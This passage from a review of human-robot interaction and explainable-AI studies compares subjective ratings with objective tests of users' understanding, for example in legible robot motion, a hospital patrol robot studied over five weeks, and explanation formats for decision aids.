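| Legibility rating | Higher | No significant difference |
| Predictability rating | Higher | No significant difference |
| Comparative questions | Slightly better (*p* = .08) | Better |

Functional motion did worst in both the test and the ratings. This difference was easy to detect, though, because Dragan and colleagues generated several functional paths for each situation and used the one with the lowest legibility score. Some of these paths seemed to head for the wrong cup until the last moment.

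The formula and the test also agree on the smaller difference between predictable and legible motion, and 17 of the 18 participants had a shorter coordination time with legible motion. Participants also rated legible motion higher, but the difference was not significant. For the statement "It was easy to predict what the robot was reaching for", the average rating was 6.00 for predictable motion and 6.61 for legible motion. A researcher who had used only the legibility scale would have found no reliable difference between the two, although legible motion was clearly better.

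The participants may still have noticed the difference. They rated a whole round of four orders, and legible motion had little or no chance to help in three of them. The researchers timed only the third order for the main comparison. An average rating of 6.00 out of 7 also leaves little room for improvement, and 18 people is a small sample. When participants compared the programs directly, they favoured legible motion, and 12 of them preferred it overall. Direct comparison seems to have worked much better than separate rating scales.

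Participants guessed faster with legible motion than with predictable motion, and 15 of 18 also finished the task sooner, but the average difference in total task time wasn't significant. Some people who had identified the cup early looked back at the robot to make sure, and so lost some of the time they had saved.

The predictability ratings are harder to defend. Legible motion is less predictable by the formula, and the robot had moved predictably in a practice round to set people's expectations. Yet participants tended to rate legible motion as more predictable. Some wrongly described the predictable motion as "inefficient" or as going towards the wrong cup at first. Dragan and colleagues call this rationalization, meaning that people found the legible motion easier to work with and concluded that it was what they would have expected.

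They support this with a correlation of .91 between legibility and predictability ratings. This is weaker evidence than it looks because the correlation pools all 54 pairs of ratings, including those for functional motion, which scored much lower on both scales. That gap would produce a high correlation even if people distinguished the two properties in the other motions.

The follow-up study is more persuasive. Sixteen people online imagined the motion they expected, watched both versions, and picked the one that matched. Without the shared tea-making task, they chose the predictable motion about 70% of the time. The reported *p*-value of .0251 matches a one-sided test of 22 out of 32 choices, so each person probably chose twice, and the test treats those choices as independent. For 11 out of 16 people, the *p*-value would be about .11. Rationalization is still a plausible explanation for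 the false descriptions, but the evidence that it disappears without a shared task is weak.

All of this work is more than ten years old. Its age probably matters less here than in studies of AI explanations, because people were judging the path of a robot arm rather than the quality of software output. But these planners followed a known formula, whereas many newer robots learn their behaviour and have no written formula that explains it.

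### Legibility only asked about, or only computed

Other researchers use the word "legibility" for a rating alone. One example is the Illegibility factor of the TOROS questionnaire. Another is an earlier study by some of the same researchers, *Increasing Transparency of Reinforcement Learning using Shielding for Human Preferences and Explanations* (Angelopoulos, Mangiacapra and colleagues, 2023), in which a robot learned by trial and error to cross a grid of squares. A "shield" in the program checked each action the robot selected and replaced it if it was unsafe. The shield also substituted an action the user preferred, such as passing obstacles clockwise, if that action was safe and the robot estimated it to be at least as good as the one it had selected.

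Each of the 26 participants saw four versions of the robot: with the user's preferences, with explanations, with both, and with neither. They then rated from 1 to 7 how well they understood why the robot moved that way ("legibility"), how well they understood what it would do next ("predictability"), and how much it behaved as they expected ("expectability"). The version with both features scored significantly higher than the version with neither on all three. The version with only explanations did no better than the version with neither, and the version with only preferences did not do significantly better on any of the three.

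These results describe how the robot seemed to people. The study could not have tested legibility in the sense used for robot arms, because the participants chose the robot's destination and so had no goal to infer. It could have tested predictability, for example by asking them to name the next square before the robot moved. Without such a test, we can't tell whether the combined version helped people anticipate the robot or whether they simply liked a robot that did what they asked and told them so. The ratings for explanations alone make the second possibility plausible. Angelopoulos and colleagues suggest that people felt disregarded when the robot explained its actions but ignored their preferences.

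Some recent work has the opposite gap. *The Mirror Agent Model* (Persiani and Hellström, 2026) extends computed legibility to agents that have a learned style of behaviour instead of a destination. Its simulated agent crosses tunnels with patches of different colours and tries to walk on the colour it prefers. When the program rewards the agent for making that preference obvious, it avoids the other colours and its legibility score rises from .30 to .51, but its rate of crossing a tunnel without hitting an obstacle falls from 99% to 87%. A milder setting gives two thirds of the gain in legibility with a success rate of 96%.

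Persiani and Hellström evaluated this behaviour with simulations and by inspecting the paths. Results with robot arms suggest caution about the strongest setting, because a computed score can keep rising after human observers stop benefiting. Persiani and Hellström did test people on a related problem in *Informative Communication of Robot Plans* (2025). Participants had to guess a warehouse robot's goal from its description of its plan. They guessed much sooner when the robot began with the most informative steps, such as "I will grab a red circle", than when it described its plan in order from the start or from the end.

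### Showing what influences a robot's speed

de Heuvel, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Immersive Explainability*, collected both a test and ratings for a robot with learned behaviour. A neural network steered the robot around furniture in virtual reality, using a lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser beams. The researchers calculated how strongly each distance reading affected the robot's forward speed. They then drew a white outline around each object in the scene, thicker for objects with more influence. These influence values are called attributions.

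The 24 participants watched 12 scenes with each of four displays: the outlines, the lidar beams, both, and neither. In each scene, the robot drove for three seconds and stopped. Any outlines or beams stayed visible for one more second, and then participants ranked five objects by their importance to the robot. After each set of scenes, they filled in the Subjective Information Processing Awareness scale and rated trust.

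The ranking score was Kendall's τ, which is 1 for a perfect ranking, 0 for one no better than chance, and −1 for a reversed one. It averaged .52 with the outlines and .42 without them, a statistically reliable improvement. Five objects make ten pairs, so, ignoring ties, people put only about half a pair more in the right order with the outlines (7.6 pairs, compared with 7.1 without).

The self-reports improved too, from 4.6 out of 7 with neither display to 5.5 with the outlines. The lidar beams also raised the self-reports to 5.5 but made no significant difference to the ranking, so the ratings alone wouldn't show that only the outlines improved the test score. Showing both displays gave 5.6, so the beams added almost nothing to the self-reports once people had the outlines.

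The higher rating for the beams may reflect real knowledge. Part of the scale covers whether people can perceive the information the robot uses, and the beams show what it can detect. The ranking task doesn't test that knowledge, so people who saw the beams may have correctly felt that they knew more about the robot's senses while learning nothing about which object mattered most.

The ranking task's bigger limitation is that the correct answers came from the same attributions that determined the outlines. Participants who saw the outlines had effectively seen the answers, yet they did only slightly better. Small differences in outline thickness were hard to see, and de Heuvel and colleagues found that people also relied on common sense, such as ranking objects higher if they were large or close to the robot's path. The attributions also cover only forward speed, so an object that made the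 robot turn without slowing down could count as unimportant. The test therefore measures how well people absorbed one partial explanation of the robot, and participants did not have to predict where it would go next.

Trust ratings did not change significantly with any display. The trust item measured calibration, roughly whether people felt able to judge when to trust the robot. A modest gain in ranking objects may not have given them much reason to feel that they could.

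## A hospital robot over five weeks

Most participants in the studies of robot motion and displays met the robot only once. People who work beside a robot see it every day, and after a month they may understand it better or may simply be used to it. Gebellí and colleagues followed the rehabilitation unit's nursing staff for five weeks to see how their subjective and objective understanding developed. Few earlier studies had done this with robots. In *Mental Models of a Mobile Shoe Rack*, Rueben, Klow and colleagues also conducted a long-term study of how people form mental models of a robot, but it was qualitative and meant to generate hypotheses.

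The patrol robot was a TIAGo LITE, a mobile base with a touch screen on its chest. PAL Robotics, which makes it, employs two of the study's four authors. The researchers had spent seven months designing the robot's job with the staff, and during the study it travelled more than 78 km and made 7,656 room visits. The 31 participants were 9 nurses and 22 nursing assistants. Only two had been actively involved in the design. Participants were given a questionnaire before a hands-on tutorial, right after it, and then weekly. Because of holidays and changing shifts, about 15 people answered each time, which gave 105 questionnaires.

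Each questionnaire had six multiple-choice questions with five options each. After every answer, staff rated the statement "I am sure about this answer" from 1 to 7 and ticked where the answer came from: the tutorial, using the robot, the "explain me more" button in the phone app, someone else, or "I guess it". The article reports both test scores and confidence ratings on a scale from 0 to 1.

### What the staff had the means to learn

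Gebellí and colleagues compared trends in the two measures rather than their levels. They also divided the questions by whether a staff member had had any access to the answer. A feature of the robot was *learnable* for someone if the tutorial, the robot's visible behaviour or an explanation in the app had given that person the relevant information, and *unlearnable* otherwise.

| Question | Learnable for staff who had … |
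|---|---|
| What happens after someone presses the "I handle it" button? (two questions) | attended the tutorial |
| What will the robot do after a "closed door" alarm? What should staff do when it is obstructed? | worked while the robot was running |
| How does the robot detect a standing person? How does it detect a closed door? | pressed "explain me more" and received an explanation related to that question |

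People's confidence should rise only for learnable features if it follows their knowledge, but for unlearnable ones too if it follows familiarity with the robot. Gebellí and colleagues predicted that confidence would rise for both kinds of feature, and test scores only for learnable ones.

In the table of results, a dagger marks those that they report as statistically significant.

| Comparison | Features | Subjective understanding | Objective understanding |
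|---|---|---|---|
| Before and after the tutorial | Learnable | .14 → .53 † | .13 → .42 † |
| | Unlearnable | .16 → .41 † | .24 → .30 |
| Up to one week and at least one month of work | Learnable | .36 → .58 | .30 → .37 |
| | Unlearnable | .27 → .45 | .20 → .17 |
| Correlation with hours logged in to the app | Learnable | .62 † | .10 |
| | Unlearnable | .30 † | −.40 † |

### The tutorial made people surer of things it had not covered

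The tutorial comparison is the cleanest of the three, because the same 19 people answered before and after. For the features the tutorial explained, confidence and scores both rose a lot. For the other four questions, confidence rose from .16 to .41, while the score rose from .24 to .30, an increase that could easily be chance (*p* = .37).

Confidence and scores are on different scales, so we compare each measure only with itself. Confidence rose by .39 for explained features and by .25 for unexplained ones, nearly two thirds as much. Scores rose by .29 for explained features and by .06 for unexplained ones, about a fifth as much. The tutorial seems to have raised people's confidence well beyond what it taught them.

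The staff went from having almost no confidence in their answers to having some, but they did not become sure of things they didn't know. Before the tutorial, when they had never met the robot, their average rating for the same questions was about 2 out of 7. Their later confidence score of .41 is a rating of about 3.5, still below the middle of the scale.

Participants may also have learned something about the unexplained features. Their score before the tutorial, .24, was close to the .20 expected from guessing. The 19 people answered four questions each, getting about 18 of 76 answers right before the tutorial and 23 after it. By a rough calculation from the *p*-value, the data are compatible with a true gain as large as .20. A small gain would be unsurprising, since someone who has just watched the robot drive around may well work out what to do when something blocks its way.

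The questionnaire's questions about the "I handle it" button are printed in almost the same words, so unless this is a printing error, the gain for explained features was measured on only one fact. The staff also answered the same six questions twice on one occasion, and people may feel surer of an answer because they have given it before. A group that answered twice without a tutorial in between would have shown how much of the rise in confidence came from repetition.

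### More use, more confidence and lower scores

The comparison by weeks of work showed no significant change in any measure, although the averages mostly moved in the predicted direction. Its statistics are hard to reconcile. The two groups have 51 members in total (23 and 28), but only 31 people took part in the study. Some people must have been counted more than once, which violates the test's assumption that observations are independent. The *p*-values also don't fit the sizes of the differences. For groups this large, the rise in confidence for learnable features (*d* = 0.83) would normally give a *p*-value of about .005, not the printed .10. All four printed *p*-values are close to what two groups of nine would give, so the analysis may have used fewer data than the article states.

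Gebellí and colleagues suggest that using the robot may affect understanding more than just working in the same space. The comparison between weeks is too uncertain to support that, but it does show that staff who had worked with the robot for a month answered only 37% of the learnable questions correctly. Those questions included ones they could have answered by watching the robot.

Staff who had spent longer logged in to the app were more confident about unlearnable features (*r* = .30) but scored lower on them (*r* = −.40). For learnable features, confidence rose strongly with use (*r* = .62), while scores barely rose (*r* = .10). So even for features staff could have learned, their confidence was a poor indicator of whether they had learned them.

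The article gives a *p*-value of .004 for the correlation of .30, but with 67 questionnaires it should be about .014, which is still significant. The printed figure has probably lost a digit. A bigger problem is that the 67 questionnaires came from at most 31 people, and the analysis treats repeated answers from one person as if they came from different people. Counting 31 people once each would give *p*-values of about .10 for the rise in confidence and .03 for the fall in scores. This correction is too harsh, because a person's answers in week 5 add some information to their answers in week 1. But it leaves the rise in confidence for unlearnable features as a borderline result, and the fall in scores as a somewhat firmer one.

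The correlations also combine changes within each person with differences between people. Nobody assigned staff to use the app more or less. Staff who enjoy new technology may have logged in for longer and been more confident from the start, in which case using the robot did not make them confident. Login time is also a rough measure of use, as Gebellí and colleagues acknowledge, because a nurse can stay logged in for a whole shift and hardly look at the phone.

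The way the researchers sorted the questions could also have lowered heavy users' scores on the unlearnable features. By this stage, only two questions still counted as unlearnable for most staff, both about how the robot detects things. When someone read an explanation related to one of these, the researchers moved that question into the learnable group. Suppose the question about doors is easier to guess than the one about standing people, and heavy users are more likely to have read about doors. Their unlearnable score would then depend only on the harder question, so it would be lower even if no one's beliefs had changed.

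Sorting the questions in this way may also have raised the confidence of heavy users. A nurse has more reason to press "explain me more" when she doubts her answer. After many hours of use, the questions that remain unlearnable may therefore be mostly those that people felt no need to ask about. Researchers could check for both problems by analysing the two detection questions separately and following each person's answers from week to week.

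The ratings are also narrower than perceived transparency. "I am sure about this answer" measures confidence in one fact, and a nurse could be unsure how the robot detects a closed door but still find its behaviour easy to follow. Gebellí and colleagues found that average confidence across the six questions correlated strongly with the rating of overall understanding (*r* = .80), though pooling questionnaires from before and after the tutorial inflates that figure. But the TOROS questionnaire also measures whether a robot seems predictable and explains itself well, which neither rating covers.

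### Wrong beliefs that nothing corrects

Gebellí and colleagues had expected scores for unlearnable features to stay level and were surprised when they fell. They attribute the fall to the robot working in ways people do not intuitively expect. In their account, staff form a plausible but wrong idea of how it works, and nothing corrects it because they never see or ask for the relevant information. Growing more comfortable with the robot also makes them surer of everything they believe about it.

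One way to test this account is to compare heavy users' scores with .20, the score expected from guessing. If they score well below that, they are probably choosing the same wrong answer for a reason. The average after a month of work was .17, too close to .20 to show this. It would be more informative to know which wrong options people chose and whether heavy users agreed on them.

The main evidence for the explanation is the sources people gave for their answers. Before the tutorial, most chose "I guess it". Over the following weeks, those with medium or high confidence increasingly chose "using the robot". But "I guess it" remained common among medium-confidence answers throughout the study, which Gebellí and colleagues had not expected. They conclude that many people feel fairly sure of things they have only imagined.

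That seems a little strong. Medium confidence means a rating from 3 to 5, and a 3 is hardly "fairly sure". Someone who ticks "I guess it" also knows she is guessing. Wrong answers that people rated 6 or 7 for confidence and credited to using the robot would support the explanation best, because those people would not have known they were guessing.

The questionnaire had no "I don't know" option, which made it harder to tell users who didn't know an answer from those who were mistaken. The group's earlier framework had recommended including one. In *Evaluating the Impact of Explainability on the Users' Mental Models of Robots*, Gebellí, Ros and colleagues (2024) distinguished the *completeness* of a mental model, how much of the robot it covers, from its *correctness*, how accurate the covered parts are. A nurse who has no idea how the robot detects a closed door has an incomplete model, while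 one who believes that it looks for the door handle, when it really checks for a free path into the room, has an incorrect one. Both get the question wrong, but only the second may act on a false belief, for example by expecting an alarm when a trolley hides the handle of an open door.

The 2024 framework also predicted that perceived understanding would start too high and fall towards real understanding. This prediction was based on research on the illusion of explanatory depth, people's tendency to think they understand how things work better than they do. On the ward, perceived understanding instead started very low and rose. One likely reason is that the staff gave their first ratings before they had met the robot, and few people would claim to understand a machine they have never seen. People may need some familiarity with a machine before they overestimate how well they understand it.

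### Other systems that people used for days or months

An older study with a music recommender gives a similar result. Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2012), in *Tell Me More?*, had 62 people use an internet radio program that chose songs for them and took their feedback. Everyone had a basic tutorial, and about half were also taught how the program selected songs. All the participants took a six-question test on the first day and again on the fifth, and the researchers did not tell them which answers were right.

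The group with the longer tutorial did better on the test both times, and neither group's average score changed significantly. But the other group's confidence in its understanding rose from 4.5 to 5.25 out of 7, while the longer-tutorial group's went from 5.6 to 5.3. The confidence ratings therefore showed which group understood the program better on the first day but not on the fifth, although the difference in test scores was just as clear. A designer comparing the two tutorials would have learned more from users' ratings on the first day than from ratings collected after users had a few days to settle in.

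However, confidence doesn't always rise. In *How it Works* (2007), Tullio, Dey and colleagues interviewed eight office workers during a six-week study of screens that showed, from red to green, whether their managers could be interrupted. The system estimated this from signals such as typing and talking. Over time, the workers dropped many of their wrong ideas about what it sensed, but they named no more of the right signals in the last week than in the first (about two on average). Their general picture of how it worked hardly changed. One participant believed throughout that the manager set the colour by remote control, and supposed that the manager had forgotten to change it when it seemed wrong.

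Yet several of these people said at the end that they had little confidence in their explanations. This may be because the researchers asked them every week to describe how the system worked, and trying to do so showed them that they couldn't. The ward staff only had to choose an option. *Not Just Novelty*, a 2024 study that followed 12 users of an AI workflow over 120 sessions, also found stable descriptions. The users mostly called the workflow a "tool" or a "content generator" both before and after they became familiar with it. Neither label is right or wrong, though, so their consistent use is little evidence of understanding.

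Research on cars gives better evidence about feedback. In *An Examination of How Longer-Term Exposure and User Experiences Affect Drivers' Mental Models*, Carney, Gaspar and colleagues (2022) tested 39 new owners of cars with adaptive cruise control, which adjusts a car's speed to the traffic ahead. The owners took the same test six times over about six months. Their scores improved, mainly because they learned more about what the system could not do, such as react to a traffic cone in the road. Drivers can discover these limits by using the car. An earlier experiment by Beggiato and colleagues, which the report cites, found that drivers were less aware of limits they had not directly observed.

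This fits the explanation from the hospital study, which an experiment also supports. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Change in Mental Models of ADAS in Relation to Quantity and Quality of Exposure* (2023) varied the number and kinds of unusual situations that drivers met in a simulator. According to ITS Digest's *Exposure to Edge-Cases Helps Drivers Use ADAS*, drivers who met both routine situations and rare ones that a driver-assistance system handles badly understood the system better than drivers who met only routine ones. Their understanding depended on what they saw the system do, not only on how long they used it.

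In *Longer-term exposure vs training*, Carney, Gaspar and Horrey report that six months of driving improved some owners' understanding of their cruise control, but not to the level of people in an earlier study who had received a short, thorough introduction. The owners' test scores also failed to predict how they responded when the cruise control reached its limits in a simulator. A knowledge test can therefore be a poor substitute for watching what people do, even when it reveals more than a confidence rating.

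People can learn much faster when the outcome is clear each time. In *Learning to Trust* (2026), participants judged over 50 trials whether an AI was right, based on the confidence it displayed. Their accuracy rose from 62% in the first ten trials to 86% in the last ten. One version reversed the signal, so that high confidence meant the AI was more likely to be wrong, and accuracy still rose from 42% to 69%. Participants could hardly have learned this without finding out when the AI had been wrong. But learning to read one signal is much easier than working out how a robot detects a closed door, and the experiment gave participants feedback far more often than a ward would.

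Changes in confidence are hard to interpret on their own. In *How Does Delegation in Social Interaction Evolve Over Time?* (2026), blind people used a navigation robot over several weeks. Some became more confident as they got to know its movements and descriptions, while others stayed the same or became less confident in the third week. A fall like that could mean that someone is losing track of what the robot does or has noticed a limit they had missed before, and only a test could show which.

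If missing feedback is the problem, the patrol robot should probably give explanations without waiting for staff to press a button, because people who feel no need for an explanation will not ask for one, even if they misunderstand the robot. In *When to Explain*, Love, Bermejo and colleagues (2026) tested a robot that fetches objects in the homes of eight older adults. The participants showed little interest in how the robot made decisions, but several wanted to know why it had failed when it did, so that they could fix the problem. Even that preference was unstable, as some preferred no explanations at all in a later group discussion.

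Explaining everything to everyone would waste the time of busy staff. Gebellí Guinjoan, Garrell Zulueta and colleagues (2025), in *Personalised explanations in long-term human-robot interactions*, from the same group as the hospital study, propose that a robot keep a record of what each user knows and give less detail about familiar ideas. They compared three designs based on language models, using a hospital patrol robot as one of the scenarios. The best design first wrote an explanation and then adapted it to the user, shortening it only when the record contained related knowledge. They evaluated the explanations but did not test whether staff understood the robot better after weeks of receiving them. The record would also need regular checking, because in the office study, people who learned of a new signal from the screen had nearly always stopped mentioning it by the following week.

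## Eight kinds of explanation from a decision aid

In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Silva, Schrum and colleagues (2022) compared seven forms of explanation, including sentences, diagrams and percentages, with no explanation. The 286 participants, recruited through Mechanical Turk, answered multiple-choice questions with advice from a virtual agent and then rated the agent on a new 30-item explainability survey.

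Each question came with a short story about an imaginary person. In one, Carl gets to work stressed by his commute and wants no further stimulation. Participants had to say whether he drinks tea, coffee, whisky or soda. They saw a picture of a small humanoid robot, the agent's suggestion and, in seven of the eight groups, an explanation. After answering, they saw the correct answer and their running score. The agent was wrong on five of the 14 questions, including the one about Carl, and each time its explanation supported the wrong answer.

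| Group | What participants saw with the suggestion | Rated explainability | Trust rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual | The second-likeliest answer, and what would have to change to make it the likeliest | 177 | 64.7 |
| Case-based | Three similar stories with their answers | 172 | 66.2 |
| Templated language | A sentence naming the most relevant feature of the story | 170 | 63.5 |
| Feature importance | A relevance score for each feature | 167 | 61.8 |
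| Crowd-sourced | The percentage of experts who agreed with the suggestion | 166 | 60.5 |
| Decision tree | A flow chart with three true-or-false checks | 164 | 61.0 |
| No explanation | Nothing more | 158 | 63.1 |
| Probability scores | A probability for each of the four answers | 145 | 61.3 |

Counterfactual explanations are probably the least familiar of these. *Imaginative Thought* gives the example of a bank customer who learns that she would have got her loan if she had asked for $2,000 less.

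### Thirty statements, all about how it seemed

Silva and colleagues took most of the survey's statements from earlier questionnaires and added some of their own. The statements include "I understood the agent's reasoning", "The explanations were useful" and "I could not figure out how the agent arrived at its suggestions". People rate each statement from 1 to 7. The researchers reverse the ratings of the ten negative statements, so that a 1 becomes a 7, and then add up all the ratings.

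Scores should therefore run from 30 to 210, with a midpoint of 120. The reported averages support this reading, because nobody could have scored above 130 if the researchers had subtracted the answers to the negative statements.

Some statements describe abilities that a researcher could test, such as repeating the agent's steps, but the survey records only whether people agree with them. Silva and colleagues group these statements under "simulatability", although the survey does not test anyone's predictions. They also call the total score "explainability", so readers could easily misread their conclusion that explainability improves performance as a finding about the explanations. *Cognitive transparency and trust calibration in explainable AI systems* avoids this by stating that it treats explainability as users' perception.

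### A strong link with trust and a weak one with accuracy

Silva and colleagues compared the survey scores with a trust questionnaire, a questionnaire on the agent's social competence (such as whether it seemed kind and intelligent), and the number of questions people got right. They used Spearman's correlation, which ranks everyone on each of two measures and then correlates the ranks.

| Rated explainability and … | Correlation | Shared variation in ranks | Chance that the higher rater of two people is also higher on the other measure |
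|---|---|---|---|
| Trust rating | .56 | 31% | about 70% |
| Social competence rating | .43 | 18% | about 65% |
| Accuracy | .15 | 2% | about 55% |

The third column is the square of the correlation. The last column is an estimate that assumes roughly bell-shaped scores and ignores ties. If we pick two participants at random and guess that the one who found the agent more explainable also answered more questions correctly, we will be right about 55% of the time, only slightly better than chance.

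With 286 people, the data are compatible with a true correlation between about .03 and .26. The contrast with trust is also somewhat exaggerated. A 14-question test measures ability only roughly, which weakens any correlation with it. The same people gave both ratings in one sitting, and someone who tends to answer generously will do so on both, which strengthens the correlation between the ratings. Even so, if the correlation with the test were .30, twice the observed value, the two measures would share only 9% of their variation.

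The direction of influence is also unclear. People filled in the survey after seeing their running score throughout the session, so those who were doing well may have thought better of the agent. Careful readers may also have found the explanations easier to follow and answered more questions correctly, even if the explanations didn't help them.

### The ratings changed more than the answers

Participants rated probability scores significantly lower than every other kind of explanation. Accuracy, trust and the time people took did not differ significantly between the eight groups.

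With about 36 people in each group, the study could reliably detect only differences between two groups of about two thirds of a standard deviation or more. It could easily have missed a smaller gain in accuracy that would still matter to a designer. But it gives no evidence that the explanations people rated highest led to better answers. Other experiments have had mixed results on whether explanations improve decisions at all, as Haag notes in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, a meta-analysis with 4,589 participants.

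People who found the agent more explainable tended to trust it more (the correlation was .56), but changing the explanation did not reliably change their trust. The average trust rating was 64.7 in the group with counterfactual explanations and 61.3 in the group with probability scores, a difference that was not significant. Silva and colleagues conclude from the correlation that an explainable agent is "inherently more trustworthy", but if that were so, we would expect the counterfactual group to trust the agent clearly more.

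Survey scores also had no significant relation to how often people accepted the agent's advice, whether the advice was right or wrong. This is a little hard to reconcile with their correlation with accuracy, because on the nine questions where the agent was right, accepting its advice meant answering correctly. Probably both relations are weak and only one happened to reach significance. The manuscript later includes a warning that several kinds of explanation may increase reliance on wrong advice, but its own results do not show this.

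The manuscript's appendix covers ratings of single suggestions, which were more closely related to behaviour. For each question, participants also rated two statements: "I understand the reasoning behind the agent's suggestion" and "I agree with the agent's suggestion". The understanding ratings correlated .32 with following the suggestion, only .13 with answering correctly, and .79 with agreement. Some of the correlation with agreement is reasonable, since good reasoning ought to persuade people. But we would also expect it if people rated their understanding according to whether they already liked the answer.

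### A good score for no explanation

People who received no explanation still rated the agent on statements such as "The explanations were useful." They gave it an average total of 158, or about 5.3 out of 7 per statement. Only the counterfactual group gave significantly higher ratings.

The average score with no explanation was also 13 points higher than with probability scores. By a rough calculation from the published figures, that gap is about 1.4 standard errors, so it could be chance, and we shouldn't conclude that showing probabilities is worse than showing nothing. It is harder to dismiss how high the score was with no explanation. A designer who tested only one explanation and got a score of 165 might be pleased with it, although users shown no explanation would have given nearly the same score.

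The most likely reason is that the questions needed only common sense. When the agent suggests that traffic was heavy after thousands of tourists had watched an eclipse, most people can think of a reason and may then assume the agent had the same one. The survey may work better with an agent whose decisions are hard to guess, such as one that reads medical scans. All participants had also filled in the survey once before, after five practice questions without explanations, and this may have taught them to answer it this way.

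### There was no reasoning to understand

Silva and colleagues wrote the suggestions and explanations themselves, a common technique in interface research. This made the seven forms easier to compare, since no group received worse explanations just because a program was worse. But it also meant the explanations could not be faithful, because no process had chosen the answers.

One group saw a table of probabilities such as 85%, 10%, 5% and 0%, while another read a crowd-sourced explanation saying that 85% of experts agreed with the answer. Participants rated how well they understood the agent's reasoning, apparently on a scale from −100 to 100. The average was 35 with the table and 65 with the crowd-sourced explanation. Silva and colleagues reasonably suggest that the latter lets people infer where the answer came from. But there were no experts, so the people who felt they understood the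 agent better had accepted a false account of it.

The instructions also told participants that a different agent was advising them on each question, and the robot's picture and name changed to match. Someone who agreed at the end with "I understand how the agent's decision-making process works" was therefore describing an impression of 14 supposed agents.

Accuracy therefore measured how well people answered questions about Carl and others like him, not how well they could predict the agent. They could hardly have learned to predict it, because its five mistakes followed no rule. The correlation of .15 means that a rating of explainability is a poor guide to how well people do with an agent's help. The study didn't measure objective understanding, so it can't show whether people who rate an agent as explainable understand it.

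### The case for the survey

Silva and colleagues made the survey because researchers were proposing new kinds of explanation faster than anyone could compare them, and most never tested their ideas on people. Automatic measures of explanation quality existed, but nobody had properly checked them against human judgement. Silva's team also believed that Hoffman and colleagues' explanation satisfaction scale was not designed for untrained users. A short questionnaire that works for any kind of explanation would let researchers easily compare results across studies.

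Silva and colleagues also have evidence that their survey measures something. The groups' scores did not differ after the practice questions, before anyone had seen an explanation, but did differ afterwards. The scores also correlated with trust and social competence, even though the questionnaires share no statements. Silva and colleagues describe the result as *human-rated* explainability and say the survey still needs validation with other people and tasks.

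As with TOROS, this evidence supports using the survey to learn how users perceive an explanation, but not to measure their understanding.

A 14-item version has three factors with similar internal consistency (Cronbach's alpha between .81 and .83). One factor contains only negative statements and the other two only positive ones, so part of the division may come from wording, as a reviewer suspected of TOROS. Silva and colleagues leave validating this version to later work too.

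### Neurologists and the general public

In 2024, the same group published a randomised, blinded study that compared 81 members of two American neurology societies with 284 people from the general population. Each participant received advice from a decision aid under one of the same eight conditions. The main outcomes were again test performance and ratings of explainability, trust and social competence. The lay sample is very close in size to the earlier one of 286, so the researchers may have reused most of it. If they did, only the neurologists' results are new evidence.

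Neurologists rated decision trees as more explainable than the general population did, and as more explainable than probability scores. This makes sense because doctors often use flow charts for diagnosis and treatment. As before, the kind of explanation did not predict performance.

Rated explainability did predict performance, but the relation changed with expertise. In the 2022 sample, people who found the agent more explainable answered slightly more questions correctly. In the new study, the combination of more neurology experience and higher explainability ratings was associated with *worse* performance (*p* = .02). A hospital could therefore be wrong to take high ratings from its senior doctors as a sign that the aid was helping them.

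The result may have arisen because experienced doctors check a familiar style of reasoning less carefully and so miss the aid's mistakes. It doesn't establish this, because it is a single finding among several outcomes, from a group with only about ten neurologists per condition. Doctors who were struggling with the questions may also have relied more on the explanations and rated them higher for that reason.

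Studies of medical images also find that expertise matters. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* reviews a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans with 82.5% accuracy unaided and 87.7% with an AI's prediction. Adding a map of the image regions that had influenced the AI raised accuracy to 88.5%, which was not a significant further gain. Another study in the review randomly assigned 118 non-experts to one of three kinds of explanation, and counterfactuals got the highest ratings for understanding, trust and satisfaction. Counterfactuals also came first for explainability among Silva and colleagues' lay participants. *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* reports that doctors who were not specialists in reading chest X-rays gained considerably from correct advice with explanations, and that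 the effects differed in size for specialists. HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* reports that expertise also made a difference in dermatology. So a rating or test result from one group may not hold for another.

### A test of prediction, with and without programming experience

A study from the same laboratory tested whether people could predict an agent's actions, which the 2022 experiment had not done. Tambwekar and Gombolay (2023), in *Towards Reconciling Usability and Usefulness of Explainable AI Methodologies*, showed 231 people short videos of a simulated self-driving car on a motorway and asked them what it would do next. Participants answered four questions without help, then again with an explanation of how the car made decisions. The explanation was a decision tree, a program written as if-else rules, or one of two texts,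 one easier to read than the other. All four explanations came from the same description of the car's policy, so participants in this study had a real process to understand.

People rated the easier text as more useful than the tree or the program. But those who had the tree predicted the car's behavior better, by an estimated margin of more than one question out of four. No format made a significant difference to trust.

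The results may differ greatly between groups of users, which the average doesn't show. Tambwekar and Gombolay also scored each person's improvement, weighted by confidence, on a scale from −8 to 8. The tree beat the easier text by 2.5 points, and the program beat it by 1.4. Among people with little computer science experience, these advantages were smaller by 2.2 and 1.4 points. If all four figures come from one model, as they seem to, these people gained almost nothing from the tree or the program compared with the text. Only 46 of the 231 participants reported any computer science experience.

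So the mismatch between ratings and tests is milder than it first appears. The easier text got the higher usefulness ratings, and by this measure it may have worked about as well as the tree for the large majority, who had no computer science experience. Ratings and scores also changed in the same direction with experience. People who knew more computer science did relatively better with programs than with text, and they rated text as more useful than programs by a smaller margin.

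### Giving people the explanations they prefer

If users differ this much, a designer might let each of them choose. *Towards Balancing Preference and Performance through Adaptive Personalized Explainability* (Silva, Schrum and colleagues, 2025) tested this idea with a simulated car that asked for directions at every junction. An assistant suggested a turn and explained it with a sentence, a decision tree or an image with the important regions highlighted. About 30% of the suggestions were wrong, and the explanations for those included something irrelevant, such as the weather. The researchers had told participants to watch for this.

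In the first experiment, with 30 people, preferences and performance agreed fairly well across formats. People liked sentences best, and they accepted wrong advice less often with sentences than with highlighted images. They ranked decision trees last and took longest to read them, but were least likely to make two mistakes in a row when using them. However, individual users who preferred a particular format did not do noticeably better with it.

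Sentences may have succeeded partly because participants could memorise them. The assistant had only six, and a few participants said they found it easier to memorise the correct ones than to apply the rule. The researchers raised the number to 47 for the second experiment and checked the new versions with 12 people. The pattern of results did not differ significantly, but a sample of 12 is too small to rule out a moderate change.

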